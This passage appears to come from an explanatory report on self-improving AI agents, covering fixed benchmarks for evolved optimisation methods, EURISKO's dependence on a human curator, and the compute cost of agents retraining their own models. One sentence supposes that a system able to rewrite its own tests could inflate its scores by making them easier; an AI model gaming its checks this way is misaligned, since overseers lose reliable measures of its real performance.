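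A fixed test can also impose a limit. Yu and colleagues apply the hyperagent idea to the design of optimisation methods and report better results than human-designed methods on three kinds of problem. They score a method by how much of the distance to the best possible answer it covers. This requires knowing the best answer beforehand, and no method can score above 1. A system that also rewrote its own tests would escape such limits, but it could raise its scores by making the tests easier. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could modify its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on a person who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

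The frozen language model is probably the more important limit on general intelligence. Zhang, Hu and their co-authors suggest that future agents could rewrite their own training programs and produce new models. Each candidate would need a training run before anyone could test it. Training eighty candidates at 5 × 10^26 operations each would take 4 × 10^28 operations, which is far less than the evolution anchor but 80 times the largest published estimate for a single model. Researchers could evolve small models instead, but they would have to check whether changes that help a small model also help a large one.
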